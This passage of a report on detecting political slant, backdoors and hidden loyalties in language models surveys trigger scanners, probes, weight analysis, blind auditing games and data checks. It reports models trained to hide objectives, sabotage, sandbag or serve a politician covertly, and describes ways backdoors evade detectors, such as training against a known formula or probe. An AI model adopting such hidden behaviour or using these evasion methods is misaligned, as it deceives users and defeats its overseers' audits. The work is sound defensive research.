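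China's rules may affect more than answers about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment with politically sensitive questions about other countries. Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about one in three answers, and DeepSeek did so in about one in four. Some answers stopped discussing the other country altogether.

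*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's "information guidance", its policy of shaping public opinion.

### Grok's changed instructions

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok suddenly changed its behaviour several times, with no sign that anyone had tampered with its training data. In May it began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, though to a user the replies could easily have looked like a planted slant. In July Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI attributed this to a change in code and instructions outside the language model, which had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. When Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions, as described earlier, it used a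 live search.

The timing of the May and July incidents suggested that the behaviour came from the model's instructions rather than its weights. The behaviour appeared abruptly and ended soon after xAI changed the instructions, whereas a slant in the weights would normally have lasted until the next version of the model. But companies can update a model without announcing it, so timing alone isn't conclusive, and outsiders mostly had to rely on xAI's own explanations.

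### Inferring stage, author and intent

Comparing versions of a model can narrow down the stage at which a slant entered, but only if the tester knows how the versions differ. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the comparison models, most of them Western, but those of the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. If both versions used the same weights, the difference between them must come from the surrounding instructions, filters or settings, but the answers alone can't rule out that Amazon altered the weights, which could also explain it.

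*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3. The researchers designed a test of how these features affect answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. If changing such a feature changes the answers, at least part of the behaviour comes from the weights, but the model could have learned it from either web text in pretraining or example answers in post-training.

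Inferring who shaped a model's answers from who benefits is even riskier. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open-weight models on ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine. Developers had fine-tuned the models from the same base model for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the model intended for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one intended for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Anyone who assumed that a pro-Russian answer came from a pro-Russian developer would have suspected the wrong model.

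Testers also cannot infer a developer's intent from a model's answers. A study by Meta's Oversight Board, reported by Fortune (2026), found that leading models, including American ones, were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. The board warned that developers could extend censorship worldwide, "intentionally or not". A refusal could result from government pressure, a cautious safety rule or a lack of critical text in the training data.

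Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats this as a preview of Pravda's strategy, but the remark doesn't show what TigerWeb's managers want. Demos found that 98% of the pages it examined from the Foundation to Battle Injustice let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG* argues that this doesn't show deliberate targeting of AI, since propagandists have long built fake sites and personas for the ordinary web. Alyukov and colleagues also caution that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The operators of a network with millions of articles and few readers may therefore be trying to impress their funders, whether or not they also want to change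 what chatbots say.

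## Trials of tools that search a model for hidden triggers

Someone who has a model's weights can search the weights and activations for signs of a backdoor, even without knowing the trigger or what it sets off. Researchers test these searches by training some models on clean data, planting backdoors in others, and checking whether a detector can tell the unlabelled models apart.

A detector can flag a clean model as tampered (a false positive, or false alarm) or pass a tampered model as clean (a false negative). Most detectors give each model a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more tampered models but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing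 gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Trials often include about as many tampered models as clean ones, which hides how much false alarms matter in practice. Suppose a model-sharing site holds 10,000 models, and 20 of them have been tampered with to add a backdoor. A detector that finds 90% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones would flag 18 tampered models and about 200 clean ones.

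correct alarms = 0.90 × 20 = 18

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200

share of alarms that are correct = 18 ÷ 218 ≈ 8%

About 11 of every 12 flagged models would be clean. But in a trial with 20 tampered and 20 clean models, the same detector would probably raise no false alarms.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest trials came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published its results in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that the programme's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks for cybersecurity tasks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

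In each round, research teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. They then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models using machines with no internet access. The first round supplied 1,000 labelled models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean and one tampered model, because a real buyer would rarely have a large collection of known examples.

The teams developed two main kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. For example, if a Trojan makes an image classifier give every input the same label, the final-layer weights for that label often have an unusually large sum. Other tools learn to tell Trojaned models from clean ones by training on labelled examples of both. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple linear classifier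 that does this without knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. Software starts with a harmless input and changes it step by step, using derivatives to find the changes that push the output furthest towards a suspicious result. If one small addition has this effect on many inputs, it may be a trigger. This is harder with text than with images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. The tool PICCOLO solved this by inserting a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 language-processing models.

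### How the two methods fared as models grew

Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has other models for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that it became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a Trojan were statistically insignificant. They suggest that one reason is spare capacity, which lets a Trojan's changes spread thinly across many weights. The changes stand out more when the main task uses most of the network's weights.

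Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially with larger models, but it needs far more computing power. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. BAIT, the tool that won both rounds on detecting Trojans in language models, therefore searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence makes the next one very probable, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the sentence and follows the most probable continuations.

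BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in one of these rounds and averaged 0.98 in its developers' own tests. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The rounds were probably easier than the real problem, which would explain the disagreement. The round with the perfect score had only 12 hidden models, and its Trojans used fixed sentences as both triggers and outputs. A backdoor that reacts to a subject and varies its wording has no fixed sentence for a search to find. One team also showed that extra training could hide a Trojan from searches that use derivatives without making it less effective.

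Detectors also had trouble moving between fields. A tool that worked on images often failed on language until its developers had substantially reworked it.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The programme found that models can develop Trojan-like weaknesses on their own. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans". An attacker who discovers one can exploit it like a planted trigger, but it is a false alarm for someone trying to detect tampering.

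One remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspected trigger just reproduces an ordinary difference between two categories. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, putting one person's nose on a picture of the other changes the model's answer even when no one has planted a trigger. Adding this check to one existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

A scanner might also report a trigger in a language model when nobody planted one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, but CrowdStrike doubts that anyone planted this behavior. Finding a trigger can show that a model is unsafe to use, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

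### The Trigger in the Haystack

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

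1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including a marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
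3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is

score = γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It is low when the question's tokens draw little on the candidate. H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write next:

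H = −Σ p × ln(p)

H is 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to its original answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, assigns nearly all the probability to one output and no longer gives its normal answer.

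The scanner found 36 of 41 tampered models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan, which requires the planted behaviour as input, on most of the tampered models.

| Tampered model | Parameters | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
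| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not reported | Not reported |

BAIT did worse here than in TrojAI, partly because it often settled on a string that scored higher than the planted output. The comparison is rough, since BAIT's percentages don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 6 or 12.

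In two of the scanner's five misses, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the planted output instead of the trigger.

All 41 models had the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same fixed output. They differed mainly in the original model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 0.1% or less in the pretraining experiments described earlier, so the models had far more to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

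The absence of false alarms is encouraging but doesn't settle much. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, the chance of seeing none among 13 clean models would be

(1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05

The trial therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of those triggers did not resemble the planted phrase. The result is relevant to propaganda because slanted answers, like insecure programs, vary in wording.

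The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to keep inexact triggers from activating a backdoor.

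Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a company's servers, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. It works best when the planted output is fixed. If the name of a country triggered a slant, the scanner would have no rare phrase to extract and no fixed response to recognise.

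### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It can warn that a running model is about to misbehave, but it doesn't search for the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.99, even for probes trained on pairs of generic, contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger. This AUC compares activations within a model, so it doesn't measure how often a probe would flag a clean model.

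The survey cautions that the signal may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector won't have. This objection is sound for inspecting a model before release, but a company that monitors a deployed model has a better chance of seeing such prompts, because the attacker must eventually send the trigger or wait for users to do so.

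Finding features inside a model that detect a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

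Triggers that consist of an idea are harder to reconstruct, and they are the kind a propagandist would want. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

A method from November 2026 never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted version and calculates how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token k:

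σ(k) = ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights at one point in the model, x(k) is the pattern that token k normally produces there, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers. The raw figure is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens strongly whatever the training is for. Khilar therefore compares it with the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from clean fine-tuned models:

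z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

Suppose a common word has a σ of 5, and clean models average 4.8 for that word with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. A word from the trigger might have a σ of 2, but if clean models average 0.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 6.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. The planted behaviour was agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, which is a little closer to slant than producing a fixed phrase. But these results come from two models with roughly 350 million parameters each. Results were similar on a third model with 0.5 billion parameters, the largest on which Khilar tested the final method. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites fell from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, which matches TrojAI's results.

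The method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training speed differed from that of the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms. A more serious problem is that an attacker who knows the formula can add it to the training penalty. In a small test, this stopped the method from identifying the trigger, although the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also found that restoring all the weights the method examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that runs it.

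### Training a clean model to match the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely touch the hidden trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the planted one. The researchers then give both models a wide range of prompts and measure the difference between their activations:

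gap = Σ over layers ‖h(suspect) − h(matched model)‖

In the Ellerholt example, tampering moved the town's activations from (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) to (1.6, 0.3, 2.0). If the matched model still had the old values, the gap in that layer would be √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The gap would be close to zero for a town nobody had tampered with.

The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by the size of the gap. Groups close in meaning to the trigger often also rank high, so an auditor can get a hint without guessing the exact condition. In tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all eight backdoored models showed much larger gaps on prompts containing the trigger than on ordinary ones.

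One of these backdoors resembled an influence operation. The model favoured redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, which was the weakest trigger signal among the eight but still clear. Near misses scored 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

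The method did less well on political censorship in ordinary Chinese models. Prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China scored 5 standard deviations above average for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B, which is within the normal range. Developers may also handle refusals differently for legitimate reasons, so even a large gap doesn't prove tampering.

An attacker could try to train the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. In a test on only one backdoor, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. A trigger made of arbitrary characters isn't close in meaning to any ordinary prompt, so ordinary prompts would give little hint of it. The main results rank prompts within a model and don't count how many clean models an auditor would wrongly suspect, so they can't be compared directly with the figure of 36 out of 41.

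### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. Their first result applies to any classifier that an auditor can query but not inspect internally. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature.

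The second result covers an auditor who can read every weight, but it applies only to simple two-layer networks whose first layer is supposed to be random. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from a subtly altered distribution. According to Khilar's summary, the proofs assume that two problems are hard to solve. To detect the change in one type of network, the auditor would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a lattice-related problem of finding a hidden wave-like pattern in noisy data. For the other type, the auditor would have to solve a hard form of sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint direction of extra variation among only a few of many variables.

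Both proofs assume that no algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. Neither proof relies on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results depend on. Refuting that hypothesis would not by itself overturn the backdoor proofs, because a running time such as 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n. At most, an attacker might need larger networks for the same protection. A direct advance on either problem would be a greater threat, so anyone relying on the proofs should check the current status of both problems.

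Khilar cites a later proof by Bogdanov and colleagues that backdoors can be hidden in a class of deeper networks even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Choudhary and colleagues extended the earlier approach, which assumes the auditor has limited computing power, to pretrained image models. None of these proofs covers a large language model.

They also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. A dishonest developer or a publisher of altered weights could do that, but an outsider who plants text on the web couldn't. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors planted through training examples are easier to expose. If ordinary training can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. The auditor couldn't reconstruct a check as hard as a digital signature, but training couldn't learn one from examples either.

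### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can make it harmless anyway. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible. Suppose the correct answer f is a linear function of the input x, with no constant term. Then for any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Adding r scrambles any trigger hidden in x before the model sees it. Repeating this with other values of r and taking the median result removes occasional errors, provided the model is right on most random inputs.

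The guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical structure, such as a polynomial or some functions built mainly from a few wave-like components. Nobody has such a formula for the right answer to a question about a border dispute, so the proof offers no protection against a slanted chatbot.

In experiments on language models, Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through ordinary safety training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made them recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations instead of its input, also without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to output its own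 trigger, which developers can then use to remove the backdoor.

TrojAI added rounds on removal in its final year. For language models, NIST scored each tool by how much it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and how much of the model's score on the MMLU exam it preserved:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (MMLU after ÷ MMLU before)

A tool that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% but lowers the exam score from 60% to 45% would have a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard from late 2024 on which the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52. An entry labelled as NIST's example code came third with 0.45. The lowest attack success rate that any entry achieved was about 40%, and that entry's models scored about 25% on the exam, no better than guessing.

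Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. CleanGen, the defence described earlier, avoided this loss of ability, but it needed a clean model running alongside the suspect one.

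## Trials of audits for slant and hidden loyalty, and checks on data

Trigger scanners search for a short piece of text that abruptly changes what a model does. They have little to find when a model has a political slant, because the slant can appear whenever a subject comes up, however the user words the question. Every statement in a slanted answer may also be true, so an auditor has to judge many answers together, which requires some idea of what a fair answer would look like.

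### The lack of an agreed neutral answer

Researchers define neutrality in different ways. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's rule that an article should present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, applies different standards to different kinds of questions, such as factual, loaded and open-ended ones, on the grounds that no single number can define neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines an answer as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups of readers with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. The study collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people.

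These definitions can conflict. Suppose nine in ten historians think a disputed meadow belongs to the town of Ellerholt. An answer that reports historians' views in proportion would pass Wikipedia's test, but it might fail Stray's because it will annoy the rival town. An answer that both towns like equally might give the minority view more weight than the evidence supports. Someone who planted a slant could defend it with whichever definition it satisfied.

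Comparing the model with an unaltered copy avoids the problem, but nobody outside the company has such a copy of a new commercial model.

### Blind audits of models with a planted secret

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test in which one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers. Three of the four teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Teams in such tests have different kinds of access to the model, which affects what they can find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could reveal it.

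Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and people who know the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When another program pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's features and for searching its training data were key to winning.

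Pooling should arguably have helped more. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of four agents would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 43%

Many agents together did no better than that, probably because they tended to fail in the same way or because the right finding got lost among wrong ones. Anthropic reports that agents fixated on their early guesses. It also developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

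Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue outside the chat format. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

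Another behaviour was a political slant. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the slant in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent started asking about AI policy. Two other tools raised the count to 15. Once the agent was asking about the right subject, it could confirm the slant fairly easily.

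These rates may overstate how well a real audit would do, because every model in the test had something to find and the agent had that information. The test also doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might find more.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, although it had recorded clear evidence against all three. That evidence was lost when the agent condensed about 2,100 conversations into one report. Averaging has the same effect. If ten conversations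 score 9 for suspicious behaviour and the other 2,090 score 2, the average is 2.03. An overall score would hide a slant on one subject in the same way, so somebody has to read the most suspicious conversations.

Auditors do much worse against models designed to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five correctly, and two of five after it was allowed to train them.

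### Finding a loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger carried out the most relevant test of hidden loyalty in May 2026. Their models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but behaved like ordinary assistants with everyone else. The researchers tried five standard auditing techniques, including asking direct questions, forcing the first words of an answer and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the tests with prompts that assumed different amounts of knowledge.

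| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and who the principal is | 17% |

The zeros are fairly solid. Each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge produced 30 answers, so across seven models the first three rows cover

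7 × 5 × 3 × 30 = 3,150 answers

None of the answers revealed the loyalty. They weren't fully independent, because the researchers wrote ten prompts per technique and ran each three times. Surprisingly, knowing what activates the loyalty didn't help the auditors at all when they didn't know whom it served.

The 17% is less discouraging than it looks, because it is a share of answers and not of models. If each answer has an independent 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, the chance of seeing nothing in 30 answers is

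(1 − 0.17)³⁰ ≈ 0.4%

So an auditor who suspects the right politician and keeps asking will probably see the behaviour. But that result came from the best technique, used on the model that showed the behaviour most often. On three other versions, no technique produced it in more than 3.3% of answers. At that rate, an auditor who read 30 answers would have more than a one in three chance of not seeing it at all.

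The auditor must also interpret the answers correctly, because provocative questions can draw partisan answers from a model that nobody has tampered with. In automated audits where the auditor knew both the politician and the activating condition, the smallest loyal model behaved loyally in 40% of conversations, while the unaltered model of the same size appeared to do so in 70%. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend repeating the questions with other politicians' names. When they did this with one loyal model, it gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the politician it was trained to favour and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

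An auditor could in principle repeat this comparison for every plausible principal and condition. Take the 25 high-priority principals from the essay on secretly loyal AIs discussed earlier, assume 50 possible conditions, and allow 20 conversations for each pair:

25 × 50 × 20 = 25,000 conversations

Lamerton and Roger consider searching even a moderately broad list too expensive. That seems a little pessimistic for the short list, which would take about 12 times as many conversations as the Anthropic audit of each model. But 2,000 possible principals would take 2 million conversations, and the right condition might still not be among the 50.

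The study didn't test methods that read activations, though these had worked in Anthropic's game. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method for auditors who have the weights. The auditor briefly trains a few of the suspect model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which can bring out hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its developers haven't yet compared it with other audits.

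### Inspecting the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the data. They gave a language model 100 randomly chosen training conversations at a time and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of planted conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

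A developer who saw even one of these conversations would have good reason to investigate, whereas the audits of the finished models gave no such reason. But the counts are very small, and the monitor missed more planted conversations than it found. A sample of 100 at the highest share should contain about 12 planted conversations, and the monitor gave only five of them the top rating.

In every sample it wrongly flagged two ordinary conversations, or about 2%. This matters more as the planted share falls. Suppose a developer screens a million documents, of which 0.001% are planted, the lowest share that still produced a lasting backdoor in the pretraining experiments. If the monitor finds 40% of the planted documents, then

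correct flags = 0.40 × 10 = 4

false flags ≈ 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

Only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct. A second, stricter check could shorten the list, but testing would have to show that it keeps the four correctly flagged documents.

The planted conversations also encouraged violence, which made them easier for a monitor to notice. An article that praises a government's border policy would be harder to notice because it looks like ordinary journalism. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write data that evades monitoring altogether, as the experiments on subliminal learning suggest. Persona vectors might detect some material that looks harmless to a reader, but only for traits that the developer thinks to check.

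### Comparing the answers of several models

An auditor who has neither the training data nor a list of suspects can look for subjects on which one model disagrees with the rest. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, developed a method for this called RAVEN. It asks several models the same question, collects six answers from each and groups the answers that mean the same thing. For each model it then calculates the entropy, with p in the earlier formula now standing for the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 if all six answers agree. The method combines this with a measure of disagreement between models:

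suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0. Divergence, which also goes up to 100, depends on how many of the other models give a different main answer and how different those answers are. The researchers reported scores of 85 or more.

Min and colleagues put 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics to five models and found unusual answers on nine of the topics. GPT-4o consistently answered that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models' answers mentioned trade-offs. Mistral's model answered that no valid philosophical arguments support uncertainty about vaccines. Neither answer is evidence of tampering, and Min and colleagues make no claim about causes. They treat a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely.

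In a controlled test, researchers made four models hostile to a public figure. RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the questions about that person, depending on the model. That is a good result for a strong, uniform slant, but the researchers already knew which subject to ask about. The method would miss a weaker slant because it flags a question only if the entropy of the model's six answers is at most 0.3. Five matching answers out of six give 0.45, so all six have to agree.

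A more basic weakness appears when several models share a slant. Suppose five models answer a question about Ellerholt, each gives the same answer every time it is asked, and every answer is either fair or hostile. For simplicity, let a model's divergence be the percentage of the other four that disagree with it.

| Hostile models | Score of each hostile model | Score of each fair model | Flagged at 85 |
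|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | The hostile model |
| 2 | 85 | 70 | Both hostile models |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | Both fair models |
| 4 | 55 | 100 | The fair model |
| 5 | 40 | – | None |

When most of the models are hostile, the method flags the fair ones, and when all are hostile, it finds nothing. Min and colleagues interpret patterns shared by most models as likely products of the data or of society. This is a sensible way to find tampering by a single company, but it treats the effects of a successful campaign on the public web as normal background.

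Models share some slants. Stray found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while those of Grok do not. Comparing the five would tend to single out Grok on questions where the others agree, whether or not its answers were closer to neutral. Models also share the tilt towards China's leadership that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language answers, so an auditor who compared them only in Chinese could have missed it. But comparing models did expose DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answers differed sharply from the rest. Auditors could also ask readers on opposing sides to rate the answers, as Stray did, which doesn't depend on any of the models being fair.

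### Which checks would stop whom

Developers can also try to keep tampering out of the model. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance recommends checks on sources, records of where data came from, digital signatures and limits on access. The table applies these measures, together with dataset monitoring, to the four actors described earlier. Its judgements are based on what each actor controls.

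| Check | Outsider who publishes text | Insider at a developer | Developer acting for a government | Publisher of altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | Hinders | Little effect, as an insider can read the filters | No effect | No effect |
| Dataset monitoring | Hinders if the text is conspicuous | Hinders if someone else runs it | No effect | No effect |
| Records of origin | Help trace the text later | Hinder if the insider can't edit them | Help only if outsiders can inspect them | Expose a missing history |
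| Signed checkpoints | No effect | Stop a swap after signing | No effect | Stop a copy from passing as the original |
| Limits on who can change a run | No effect | Hinder | No effect | No effect |

**Source filtering** has the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested reject most web pages, but they screen for language and quality, not propaganda. Blocking known outlets would also miss most of the Chinese state-scripted text in web data, because it appears mainly on other sites.

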